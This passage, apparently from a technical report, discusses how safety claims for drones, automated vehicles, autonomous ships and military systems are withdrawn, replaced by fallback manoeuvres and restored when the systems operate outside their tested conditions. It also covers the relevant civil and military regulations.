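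In *Safe, Secure and Dependable Multi-UAV Systems for Search and Rescue Operations*, Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues (2025) used these certificates on a group of drones that search for people after disasters. Separate certificates cover positioning by satellite, by camera and with help from nearby drones. The satellite certificate depends on signal quality and on whether a security monitor has detected an attack. The camera certificate depends on the camera's health and on how closely its pictures resemble the training data.

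These results determine the navigation accuracy that can be claimed for each drone. The claimed error is below 0.5 metres at the best level, below 0.75 metres when other drones help with positioning, and below one metre for two weaker methods. A drone then continues, holds its position, returns to base or lands, depending on its navigation level and the reliability of its battery, motors and communications. If no certificate applies, it makes an emergency landing. Another layer combines the results for all the drones and can give a lost drone's tasks to the others, so the search can continue after one drone's claim is withdrawn.

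In a spoofing test, the drone group detected the attack, and the other drones helped the affected one land safely without satellite positioning. Nikolaou and colleagues report 91% availability for the system and 99.8% accuracy for the search software. Neither figure measures how often a certificate allowed a claim that it should have withdrawn. Their security monitor relies mainly on alerts from software that inspects network traffic. False satellite signals arrive by radio, so detecting them in the field would need other evidence, such as the comparisons between sensors described earlier.

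The main advantage of certificates is speed, because the experts have already made the difficult judgements. Their main weakness is that they respond only to the listed conditions, so if a spoofed signal passes every check, the certificate still allows the normal claim.

### Rebutting the challenge

An exit need not end in withdrawal of the claim if engineers can answer the challenge to it. Kelly and McDermid describe a computer that has to shut down a nuclear reactor within five seconds. One branch of its safety case relies on a calculated worst-case time of 2.7 seconds, and another on a longest measured time of 2.4 seconds. Engineers then find a flaw in the tool that produced the calculation, so they can no longer rely on it, but the measurements still support the claim with 2.6 seconds to spare. Kelly and McDermid compare such a margin to a car's crumple zone because it absorbs damage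 that would otherwise reach claims higher in the safety case.

The argument is still weaker than before, so they would repeat the calculation with a corrected tool. The measurements are useful here because the flaw didn't affect them. The drone has less protection in fog because its landing camera and laser rangefinder both depend on light.

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy accept several kinds of rebuttal. Other parts of the system may compensate for a weak component, or the trigger may have come from unusual conditions that are unlikely to return. They also mention the absence of significant incidents, but this is weak evidence when the system has spent little time in the new conditions, as the arithmetic on test flights showed. It is also unsafe to assume that unusual conditions won't return if an opponent caused them.

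### Lowering confidence by degrees

Withdrawal treats a sharpness score of 0.099 as completely different from one of 0.101. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, in *ReSonAte*, instead estimate the risk continuously and invalidate the safety goal only when the estimate passes a threshold. For a single threat, their calculation is:

rate of harm = rate of the threat × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances that each safeguard works in the current conditions. Suppose someone is standing on the drone's landing spot in one landing in 1,000, and that the maker sets a threshold of 50 injuries per million landings:

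| Conditions | Software misses the person | Rangefinder fails to stop the descent | Injuries per million landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5% | 10% | 5 |
| Haze | 30% | 10% | 30 |
| Thick fog | 100% | 60% | 600 |

The drone could keep landing in haze but not in thick fog. A strict limit on sharpness might have stopped it in both. This is the best argument for a graded approach, which accounts for the safeguards that still work and avoids unnecessary cancellations.

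Hartsell and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car. Over 600 runs, they found a strong correlation between the estimated risk and actual collisions, and each estimate added only 0.3 milliseconds to the monitors' running time. But they used 300 simulated scenarios to estimate how well just one safeguard worked in different conditions. The drone's maker would similarly need tests in haze and fog to obtain the percentages in the table. Without them, the estimate of 30 injuries per million would be a guess, and its precision could make a dispatcher trust it too much.

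Like the earlier estimate for the landing software and its monitor, this calculation is too optimistic if the model leaves out a shared cause of failure, such as fog.

### Tracking risk against a baseline

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, track how far the risk has moved from the level the authorities approved. They argue that checking only the safety argument shows which claims may have failed but leaves the change in risk unclear. They are concerned about "practical drift", in which operators gradually relax safeguards to save time and nothing bad happens for a while.

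Their example, with invented figures, is an aircraft that taxis along a runway by camera. One safeguard switches off the camera software when the software malfunctions. It worked in 24 of 32 tests, or 75%. Operators then delay the switch-off to get aircraft off the runway sooner, and it works in only six of the next ten cases, which lowers the overall success rate to 71%. The runway markings are also obscured more often than expected. The estimated chance of running off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 taxi operations, about 1.5 times the baseline, but stays in the same official risk category. Operators next relax the emergency braking, and the estimate rises to 24 per 100,000, which is 15 times the baseline and above the approved level, although no aircraft has left the runway.

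The method suits slow changes across a fleet. Denney and Pai distinguish it from risk assessment during a single mission. It would be a poor guide for a drone that has just started being jammed, because old results dilute new ones. In their example, the safeguard's recent success rate was 60%, but the combined estimate fell only to 71%. After a sudden change in conditions, the old tests may no longer be relevant.

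### When all-or-nothing withdrawal is too blunt

Withdrawing the safety claim completely is the right response when nobody has evidence about the new conditions. It is also the safer choice against an opponent, who can make past failure rates irrelevant. But it goes too far if a tested safeguard still works, if the shortfall is small and well measured, or if the drone has to choose between several imperfect options. For example, a drone already in fog has to land somewhere, and withdrawing the whole claim does not help it choose where.

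The maker can provide intermediate claims by testing beyond the original limit. Suppose it completes 600 landings with sharpness scores between 0.05 and 0.1, none of them unsafe. By the same 95% calculation that gave one in 1,000 for 3,000 landings, the drone would have three levels:

| Sharpness score | Evidence | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or more | 3,000 good landings | At most one unsafe landing in 1,000 |
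| 0.05 to 0.1 | 600 good landings | At most one unsafe landing in 200 |
| Below 0.05 | None | None |

Each level that has evidence is a tested envelope with its own claim, and a conditional certificate could switch between them in flight. The maker might accept a rate of one in 200 for landings in a fenced, empty field but not in a family's garden. At a score of 0.04, the drone would still have no supported claim for landing in either place.

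## What the system does after the exit, and when the claim returns

When the dispatcher stops relying on the claim that a delivery is safe, the drone is still flying at 10 m/s and has to land somewhere. The safety case therefore needs a second claim covering the period from the exit until the drone reaches a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable state such as stopped or landed.

### The fallback claim and its evidence

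Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, set out such a claim for automated lorries that drive between logistics centres. It states that a lorry causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD, which excludes heavy snowfall. Three narrower claims support it:

- The lorry correctly determines each relevant condition, such as the type of road and the amount of snow.
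- It recognises from these values that it has left the ODD.
- It then carries out a manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition.

Loba and colleagues started from a general template that contained only the first two claims. They added the third for the lorry, and say its absence from the template points to a flaw. Without the third claim, a maker could have excellent evidence that its monitor works but none that the alarm leads to anything useful.

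Loba and colleagues suggest tracking how often a triggered manoeuvre ends in a minimal risk condition. This figure can overstate safety, because a lorry that stops just beyond a blind bend counts as a success. The maker also needs to record where each vehicle stopped and what happened around it.

The more often the system needs the fallback, the more reliable the fallback must be. Suppose the drone's maker wants exits to cause no more than one unsafe landing per 1,000 flights. If 2% of flights leave the envelope and one fallback landing in 100 is unsafe, exits cause one unsafe landing per 5,000 flights, well within the limit. If jamming causes 20% of flights to leave the envelope, exits with the same fallback cause one unsafe landing per 500 flights, twice the limit.

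The maker would need about 300 fallback landings, none of them unsafe, to support an unsafe-landing rate of no more than one in 100 by the 95% calculation used for the ordinary landings. These landings would have to take place in fog, in strong wind or without satellite navigation, so the 3,000 good landings in clear conditions do not count.

### A wider envelope

A fallback has to work in the conditions that ended normal operation, so it needs a wider envelope than normal operation does. In the German flight trial, Torens and colleagues set an upper height limit of 100 metres for the aircraft and 50 metres for its person detector. At 80 metres, the aircraft was within its own limits and could safely fly away, but its detections were unreliable, so it could not use them to choose a landing place without people.

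The delivery drone's maker might support a fallback landing in fenced fields, with these limits:

| Condition | Normal delivery | Fallback landing in a fenced field |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Daylight | Any |
| Wind | Up to 10 m/s | Up to 14 m/s |
| Camera picture | Sharpness score of at least 0.1 | Not needed |
| Satellite signals | At least 35 dB-Hz | Not needed for the last 40 seconds of flight |

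The fence replaces the camera as protection for people on the ground. This envelope also has limits, and in a 16 m/s wind neither kind of landing would have a supported safety claim.

A vehicle can also lose its fallback without warning. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, describe an automated car that reaches a construction site outside its ODD and asks a remote operator to guide it through. Halfway through, the radio connection degrades and the operator can no longer control the car. The automated system cannot be relied on to stop the car safely, because it was not designed for the conditions at the site.

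Brettin and colleagues would let the car enter the site only if a dedicated onboard system could still bring it to an adequate minimal risk condition. The quality of the connection would then matter less to the safety case. By the same principle, the delivery drone should not fly over a wide lake, even in perfect weather, if its only fallback is to land in a field.

Gyllenhammar and colleagues argue for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions, because one response cannot suit every kind of degradation. The drone might first try to return to its depot, then try to reach a fenced field, and land on the nearest open ground only if it can do neither.

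### What each fallback assumes

| Fallback | What it assumes | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The task is easier at lower speed | The camera sees nothing at any speed |
| Stop | The stopping place is safe, and others can avoid the vehicle | It stops in a motorway lane |
| Land | There is clear ground within reach | The drone is over a crowd or water |
| Switch to a simpler controller | The controller does not need the sensor that failed | Both controllers use the jammed receiver |
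| Hand over to a human | Someone is ready, understands the situation and has working controls | Jamming also cuts the control link |

If a car stops as a fallback, the car behind has to stop too. Brettin and colleagues simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection and brakes in a straight line on a city street. They varied how hard it braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and concluded that this fallback can be unsafe.

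For example, suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, 14 metres apart. If the first brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 12 metres. A driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard needs 33 metres to stop but has only 26, so the cars collide. If the first car brakes at 3 m/s² instead, the driver behind can stop in time, but the first car travels 32 metres before stopping. That could be too far if its sensors can no longer detect the road.

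Stopping a vehicle may not reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, consider a remote operator who must decide whether to leave a stopped car in a motorway lane or move it to the hard shoulder. Leaving it there exposes it to fast traffic, but moving it could be worse if the faulty car swerves or the connection drops on the way. They accept that every option may be unacceptable, and suggest restricting the ODD to places where the car can stop at an acceptable risk.

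The analysis is based on two brainstorming sessions with up to eight participants, who worked through five causes of a stop. It is useful for finding difficult situations but does not show how often they occur.

A remote operator who takes over needs reliable data about the vehicle and its surroundings, a stable connection and enough time to understand the problem. Kröger and Brettin expect errors when operators have to act suddenly after a long period with little to do, especially if they supervise several vehicles. If an operator needs 15 seconds to understand the delivery drone's position, the drone will fly another 150 metres at 10 m/s. Jamming might also leave the operator with no connection at all.

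The choice of fallback also determines which equipment must survive a fault. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, distinguish a car that must keep driving in a degraded mode from one that only has to stop. After a camera failure, a car that must keep driving might still need to see traffic approaching a junction from the side, while one that only has to stop might need just its brakes, its steering and a view of the lane ahead. A maker that has equipped a car only to stop cannot claim that it will keep driving after a fault.

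### Runtime assurance under ASTM F3269

ASTM F3269, an aviation standard, describes how an aircraft can switch from a complex controller to a more dependable one. As Torens and colleagues explain, it offers another route to certification for a complex function that engineers cannot prove safe before it enters service. On the drone, the design would work like this:

1. The learned landing software steers the drone in normal operation.
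2. A safety monitor compares the software's commands with limits that engineers set in advance.
3. If a command would take the drone outside those limits, a switch disconnects the landing software.
4. A recovery function takes over, stops the descent and climbs to a safe height.

The safety argument then depends mainly on the monitor, the switch and the recovery function. These can be simple enough for engineers to analyse and test thoroughly, though the landing software still has to work well enough that the drone rarely needs the recovery function.

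The switch must happen while recovery is still possible. Suppose the drone is descending at 3 m/s and needs half a second to detect the problem and switch. It falls 1.5 metres in that time, then another 2.25 metres as the recovery function slows the descent at 2 m/s², before it starts to climb. The monitor's limits therefore need to trigger the switch more than about 4 metres above the ground.

A monitor that checks only commands can miss a serious error. If the landing software mistakes a neighbour's patio for the landing spot, it may guide the drone to the patio with smooth commands. Torens and colleagues therefore also monitored the software's inputs in their flight trial.

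In one system for aircraft taxiing by camera, a monitor detects falling performance and switches to another neural network or a conventional controller. Switching to another network would help little with a dirty lens if both networks used the same camera. The recovery function needs to be independent of whatever caused the exit and simpler than the normal controller.

### A jammed drone told to fly home

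Flying home is a common fallback when a drone loses contact with its operator. It works if only the control link has failed. If jamming has also blocked satellite navigation, the drone no longer has the position it needs to find its way home.

The drone can estimate its position from its inertial sensors, starting from the last reliable satellite position. As with the accelerometer error in the spoofing checks, a constant acceleration error *a* adds a position error of ½ × *a* × *t*² after *t* seconds. Suppose the uncorrected error is 0.05 m/s². If the drone misjudges its tilt by only about 0.3 degrees, it mistakes enough of gravity's pull for sideways acceleration to cause an error of this size. At 10 m/s, the results are:

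| Time without satellites | Distance flown | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 m | 2.5 m |
| 40 seconds | 400 m | 40 m |
| 60 seconds | 600 m | 90 m |
| 5 minutes | 3,000 m | 2,250 m |

After one minute the drone could be 90 metres from its calculated position, enough to put it over the wrong street. If home is three kilometres away, the position error on arrival is 2.25 kilometres. Better sensors would reduce this error, but any constant sensor error still makes the position error grow in this way.

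Hovering does not solve the problem, because a drone needs a position estimate to stay in place. If it only keeps itself level, it drifts with the wind, and a 5 m/s wind can carry it almost 300 metres in a minute. Flying onwards might take it out of the jammed area, but the drone has no information about how far that area extends.

A better fallback is to land before the error becomes too large. Suppose the maker plans routes so that the drone is never more than 300 metres from a fenced field. If the drone takes three seconds to detect the jamming and 30 to reach the field, it flies for 33 seconds without satellites, and its position error reaches about 27 metres. If the clear ground extends 40 metres in every direction from the aiming point, 13 metres remain for other errors, such as an inaccurate starting position. The maker would have to show that this margin is large enough.

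A camera could extend the range by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. It could get the drone home on a clear day over distinctive streets, but it would be unreliable in fog or over a uniform field. It therefore suits an exit caused only by jamming, and the fallback needs another option for when jamming and fog occur together.

The maker can test much of this fallback without transmitting a jamming signal. Engineers can disconnect the satellite receiver during a flight and measure the drone's navigation error with a separate tracking system on the ground. This test would not show whether real jamming also disrupts the control link or other radios on board.

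Spoofing is harder to handle, because the drone may be unable to identify its last reliable position. If false signals moved the calculated position by 200 metres before the monitor raised an alarm, the inertial estimate starts with that error. The drone should instead calculate the inertial estimate from a position recorded before the spoofing began, if it can identify one, even though this means a longer period of inertial drift.

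### The 2026 UN rules for automated vehicles

Regulators have begun to require evidence for fallback as well as normal driving. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and its companion, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, sets similar rules for countries that don't.

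The rules require a safety case showing that the automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent human driver. They rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed pass/fail tests, according to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a guide from Foretellix, which sells testing software, quotes the provisions on ODD limits. The maker must explain in its safety case how it chose test scenarios "to provide reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries". Paragraph 7.3.2.14 requires some scenarios in which the system has to start a fallback. Assessors also check whether the tests cover foreseeable conditions at and beyond the boundaries. A maker that tested only on clear days would therefore have little evidence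 that its car recognises fog and responds correctly.

The regulation uses the term "mitigated risk condition" where older rules use "minimal risk condition". It sets out when a vehicle must reach this condition but not how, according to proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under that guidance, the vehicle is expected to end up fully stopped with its parking brake on. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises an SAE proposal that would require every automated driving feature to aim for a safe stopping place after an ODD exit, whether or not it has a human fallback.

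The older UN Regulation No. 157 is more specific because it covers a narrower task, automated lane keeping. It relies on a driver who can take over on request. If the driver does not respond, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before beginning its minimal risk manoeuvre, unless a severe failure requires it sooner. The car then slows down, normally in its lane, and is meant to brake no harder than 4 m/s².

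For a planned end to automated driving, such as a motorway exit, Regulation No. 157 requires the car to alert the driver to take over early enough that it can stop before that point if the driver does nothing. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in the ten seconds the driver has to respond and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s², so the alert must come at least 524 metres ahead. When sudden fog forces an end to automated driving, the car can alert the driver only once it detects the fog, and it may have to drive in the fog for those ten seconds.

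Regulation No. 185 covers many more kinds of vehicle and road, including vehicles with no driver, so a single manoeuvre would not suit them all. Makers can therefore choose a suitable fallback, but the result then depends heavily on how well assessors examine the safety case.

The new rules also leave a gap in reporting. A manufacturer must report a vehicle that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to. But according to an SAE paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the rules do not require a report when the vehicle reaches that condition in an unsafe place. Regulators could therefore miss a lorry that stops beyond a blind bend.

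Officials were still working out the details in autumn 2026. GlobalAutoRegs lists a British paper with open questions about how to define a mitigated risk condition, how to assess its risk and what must happen afterwards. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group proposed that a vehicle must keep control and fall back to such a condition if the user is not ready to drive when the handover time runs out.

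In July, Connected Automated Driving expected the new regulation to enter into force in about a month, but Foretellix gives January 2027. The later date fits the usual six-month period in which countries can object to a new UN regulation.

### Leaving the envelope at sea

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is developing the MASS Code for autonomous ships. Its drafts use the term "operational envelope" for the conditions and control modes in which a ship is designed to operate. A ship that cannot stay inside this envelope must enter a "fallback state" that its designers have prepared. Barker, Groom and Hussain expected a mandatory version of the code by 2032 (*A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, 2025).

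A prepared state is particularly important for a ship because stopping its engines does not hold it in place. A one-knot current moves it half a nautical mile in 30 minutes. Near shoals like those where the MSC Antonia ran aground, that drift could cause the grounding the fallback was meant to prevent. Anchoring works only in shallow enough water, and steering for open water requires a position the crew or system can trust, so the ship may need a different fallback for each part of its voyage.

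### What restores the claim

After a fallback leaves the system stopped or landed, someone has to decide whether normal operation can resume. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a fully automated vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after the vehicle's own checks, a human operator or both confirm that the cause of the fallback is gone. Kröger and Brettin point out that the international standard ISO 23793-1 is stricter and always requires human interaction before operation resumes.

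The right check depends on what the exit may have changed:

| Cause of the exit | What may remain afterwards | Evidence that restores the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Passing fog | Nothing | Steady readings back inside the envelope |
| Jamming | An inaccurate position | A satellite position that agrees with an independent source |
| Spoofing | A false position and false sensor corrections | A navigation restart and an independent check |
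| A violent gust | A bent camera mount or damaged sensor | Inspection and calibration |
| A long diversion | An overheated or deeply discharged battery | A battery test |

After a fog passes, meeting the return threshold the drone's maker has already set may be enough to restore the safety claim. The tests covered this drone in the conditions it has returned to, and the fog has changed neither the drone nor its software. Requiring an engineer to inspect the drone after every fog would ground the fleet without strengthening the original evidence.

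Returning to the envelope does not restore the claim if the drone itself has changed. Suppose a gust throws it against a branch and tilts its camera by five degrees. The wind then drops, the picture is sharp and all four readings are within their limits. But from 40 metres up, a five-degree error moves the apparent landing spot by about 3.5 metres. The landing tests used a correctly aligned camera, so they do not support the claim until someone corrects the alignment.

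Spoofing can leave an error that is harder to detect. The drone's navigation filter, the software that combines satellite and inertial readings, estimates the drone's position and how uncertain that position is. Suppose false signals have shifted the estimated position by 500 metres while the estimated uncertainty is 3 metres. When the true signals return, they differ from the filter's position by more than 160 times that uncertainty, so the filter may reject them as faulty and keep the false position, even though the receiver shows ten satellites at 44 dB-Hz.

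Correcting the position may not be enough either, because the false signals may also have left the filter with a wrong accelerometer correction, perhaps 0.05 m/s², that stays in use after the position is right again. If jamming then begins, the drone builds up the same 90-metre error in a minute. Restarting the filter at a known position, with correction values saved before the attack, would remove both errors.

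Human confirmation is most useful after suspected spoofing, a collision or an exit with an unknown cause. The person needs evidence that the drone's own readings cannot provide, such as a surveyed position on the ground or a calibration result, because confirmation based only on those readings adds little assurance.

The claim can return before it is wise to resume the journey. Kröger and Brettin consider a car that stopped on a motorway's hard shoulder because of heavy rain. The rain has ended and the car is back inside its ODD, but pulling out from a standstill into fast traffic is itself risky. Unless the maker tested that manoeuvre, the restored claim about motorway driving does not cover it.

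The rules for restarting also differ between countries. Kröger and Brettin report that German and Swiss operators can approve manoeuvres that the car proposes. If the car cannot move away by itself, Swiss rules allow only a driver who is physically present to move it. Kröger and Brettin find no detailed rules on whether a car with a partly repaired fault, such as the loss of its backup power supply, may continue. A maker that wants to let such a car continue needs a separate claim for the weakened vehicle, with its own speed limits and tests.

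### Restoring a claim and widening the envelope

A restored claim covers only conditions and equipment that the maker has already tested. Widening the envelope adds conditions to the claim, so it needs new evidence. If the fog lifts and the sharpness score rises from 0.04 to 0.3, the dispatcher can restore the original claim. The maker has to test landings at a score of 0.04 before it can deliver parcels at that score.

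Good results from accidental exits do not replace those tests. Suppose drones in the fleet land 40 times in thick fog over a year, with no unsafe landing. Even if these landings were representative and independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would still be about 7%. They are unlikely to be representative, because drones in the worst fog would have diverted. Records from these flights can help testers choose which conditions to test first, and an unsafe landing would be a strong reason to keep the limit.

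A maker also should not treat the fallback's wider envelope as permission for normal deliveries. The fallback was tested in fenced fields, and its accepted failure rate may be higher because the drone seldom uses it. If the drone made deliveries to family gardens in the same fog, no fence would keep people away, and the risk would arise regularly instead of rarely.

A maker can widen the envelope in small steps. It might begin with sharpness scores from 0.08 to 0.1, in light winds and over fenced ground, and continue only if the results support the next step. Barker and colleagues recommend a similar gradual expansion for autonomous ships, because many will switch between automatic, supervised and remote control during a voyage. Each mode needs evidence for the conditions in which the crew or operator will use it.

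The drone's maker could also add a condition only for a restricted form of operation. Kröger and Brettin cite proposals for small additional ODDs, such as one that lets a car drive in freezing weather, but only slowly. Similarly, the maker could allow deliveries in haze to open lawns, with a slower descent and no landings between houses. This would take fewer tests than approving every delivery in haze, provided the drone's software enforces the restrictions.

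If the maker retrains the landing software to handle fog, the earlier tests may no longer apply. The maker then has to test in fog and repeat enough of the clear-weather tests to show that the original claim still holds.

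## Military operation outside the tested envelope

A delivery drone that loses satellite navigation over a town can abandon its parcel and land in a fenced field. If an army uses the same model to fly blood to wounded soldiers, the enemy chooses when and how to jam it, and gains most by jamming it when the blood is most urgently needed. There may be no safe field within reach, and a soldier may bleed to death if the drone turns back.

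In military operations, an enemy may deliberately create conditions that the maker did not test, and abandoning a mission can lead to deaths. Civilian operators seldom face both difficulties at once. Test ranges can reproduce only part of what an enemy might transmit, so armed forces have to decide in advance what a system does outside its tested envelope and who may order it to continue.

### The US directive on autonomous weapons

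Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets US policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. It was first issued in November 2012 and most recently updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. President Trump signed it on 5 June, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so the deadline was 3 September. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The terms below are from the January 2023 version and may have changed since.

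The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* has two rules that bear on leaving the tested envelope. First, testing and training must ensure that a weapon works as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Second, the weapon must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further operator input before continuing.

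Suppose an armed drone is assigned to search a square four kilometres across for an enemy radar. It is 300 metres inside the edge when jamming makes its position uncertain by 500 metres. It may already be outside the square, so it has to break off the search or refer the decision to its operator. If the jamming has also cut the radio link, it can only break off. Spoofing is more dangerous because it can give the drone a false position well inside the square, so the drone would continue the search without alerting its operator, even if it were outside.

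The directive also requires an extra review by senior officials if a weapon on an uncrewed vehicle normally attacks only targets that an operator has selected but could choose new ones by itself after losing communications. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review of other autonomous weapons when the military need is urgent, but cannot waive the legal review.

The words "realistic and practicable" leave testers to judge which countermeasures to include, and an enemy may use one they left out. Monitoring in service is therefore essential but not guaranteed. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits US government programmes for Congress. The office asked ten officials about ten military AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would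 continuously monitor their project after deployment. The ten came from more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage, so the survey does not show how common the problem is.

### British rules for AI outside its design conditions

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) deals with exits more explicitly. It warns that nobody can expect AI to be reliable outside its ODD, and that errors are possible inside it too. Its main requirements are:

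- Anyone who buys a civilian robot for military use must identify the "military delta", meaning the difference between the conditions it was designed for and those of military service, and test how far its performance drops.
- Developers must demonstrate safe behaviour when the AI receives inputs from outside its ODD.
- Users must monitor the surroundings often enough to know that the system is still inside its ODD.
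- If exits are reasonably likely, including those an adversary causes, the assurance must cover the system's behaviour during them.

Military use exposes the blood-delivery drone to conditions that its civilian landings did not cover, including jamming, spoofing, smoke and unfenced landing sites. The civilian manufacturer's 3,000 successful landings are still evidence that the drone can land safely on clear days without interference, but the army needs its own tests for all other conditions.

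The ministry asks developers to consider whether a system should "fail safe" by going to a harmless state, as when a drone lands, or "fail operational" by continuing to do its job, perhaps less well. A radar that warns a base of incoming missiles might need to fail operational, because turning it off would remove the warning.

The policy also requires users to take a system out of service if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. But it accepts that ethical risks may sometimes have to be traded against military effectiveness, and makes a senior officer responsible for ensuring that people identify and manage those trade-offs. It does not specify how great the military need must be to justify continuing a mission after a system leaves its operational design domain.

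### Officers who may accept a risk to life

British forces name the people who may make that judgement. They adopted this duty-holder system after Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 report on a Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger.

Spayne, Lacey and colleagues explain in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* that the Royal Navy follows civilian safety rules where it can, but a duty holder may approve a departure from them for military gain. The greater the risk to life, the more senior the duty holder has to be. A ship's commanding officer can accept minor risks but must refer major ones upwards. In an emergency, the commanding officer may deliberately break a limit without approval, but is then accountable for the decision however many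 lives it endangers.

At present, one set of specialists certifies that equipment is safe to operate, and another trains people to operate it safely. Spayne and colleagues think this arrangement works poorly for AI. A learned system takes over some of the operator's judgement, but the people who train sailors are not equipped to check training data. Spayne and colleagues propose a third kind of assurance, that a system is "safe to operate itself safely", and expect that some systems will never qualify. Without this assurance, a duty holder may have to accept a risk that no specialist has been able to estimate.

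A document called the release to service sets further limits for military aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA1300 Issue 3*, an older version of the rule, applied those limits "from peacetime training to war". The Authority's proposed amendment, *NPA 25 17*, replaces "war" with "all operational activities". Under either wording, going to war does not by itself widen an aircraft's permitted envelope.

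The regulation provides for exceptions in one article on "Operational Emergency Clearance" and another on "Clearance with Limited Evidence", so it treats urgent need and thin evidence as separate grounds. Both are formal clearances, which are different from a pilot deciding to ignore a limit. The Military Aviation Authority's *MAA RI 2022 03* (2022) excludes Operational Emergency Clearance from the permits for in-service military aircraft that civilian organisations operate.

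### Accepting a risk does not restore the claim

A commander can decide that a mission is worth the risk, but that decision adds no evidence about how the system behaves, so the safety claim stays withdrawn.

Suppose a wounded soldier has a 50% chance of dying without a blood delivery and a 20% chance with one. The drone carrying the blood would have to fly through jamming that no test covered. The commander guesses that it will get through half the time, so sending it lowers the soldier's risk by an average of 0.5 × 30 = 15 percentage points. The drone might also crash into a medic at the landing spot. If those are the only two lives at stake, sending it is the better choice unless the chance of killing the medic is above 15%. The commander can reasonably decide to send it without knowing whether it makes fewer than one unsafe landing in 1,000.

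If the cargo were spare batteries that nobody needs until tomorrow, the flight would no longer be worth the danger, even though the drone, the jamming and the evidence would be the same. The commander's approval of the first flight therefore does not show that the drone is safe.

A good log entry by the commander states that the safety claim does not apply, names the officer who accepted the risk, and limits the acceptance to one flight or one day. An entry that reads "cleared for flight in jamming" could lead the next commander to think that someone had tested flight in jamming. The UK Ministry of Defence requires risk owners to understand such uncertainty and to explain the resulting risks to everyone involved in the operation. A medic who has been told of the risk can then stand well back from the landing spot.

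A few good flights through the jamming would not restore the claim either, because the enemy can change the jamming before the next one.

### Whether to continue or stop

People who would let a system continue argue that stopping can also be dangerous. If an air-defence battery shuts down whenever it meets unfamiliar jamming, missiles will reach the people it was protecting. A strict stopping rule also gives the enemy an easy way to disable the system. A person who takes over from the machine may never have faced those conditions either. The UK Ministry of Defence lets developers argue that AI is acceptable because it is no riskier than the people or equipment it replaces.

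US leaders have recently put more weight on the risks of delay. KJZZ quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as arguing in January 2026 that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". In September, Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Officials may give temporary approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the Pentagon issued a corrected copy of the memo in November.

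These arguments have limits. An enemy can exploit a system that always continues, for example by sending false signals that make it fire at the wrong target. Comparing the machine with a human requires evidence of how both perform in the new conditions, and after an exit the machine's test evidence doesn't cover those conditions. The memo also makes refusal harder by requiring an official who rejects a request to sign an explanation. It bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. If officials don't count a new kind of jamming as such a change, they could keep relying on tests that no longer apply.

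Supporters of a hard stop emphasise that the person who accepts the risk is often not the person who may be hurt:

| System | In danger if it continues | In danger if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Blood-delivery drone | People near the landing spot | The wounded soldier |
| Air-defence battery | Friendly aircrew and airline passengers | People in the area under missile attack |
| Armed drone | Civilians near the target | Troops who asked for support |
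| Radio jammer | Civilians who lose emergency calls | Troops under attack by drones |

A commander who operates a missile battery outside its tested envelope may endanger airline passengers who never agreed to the risk, and a missile launch cannot be undone. If the same software runs in 40 batteries, all 40 may make the same mistake on the same day. Removing the crew does not protect bystanders. Spayne and colleagues imagine a warship that evacuates its sailors before an almost suicidal mission and then fights by itself, but it would still endanger a nearby fishing boat.

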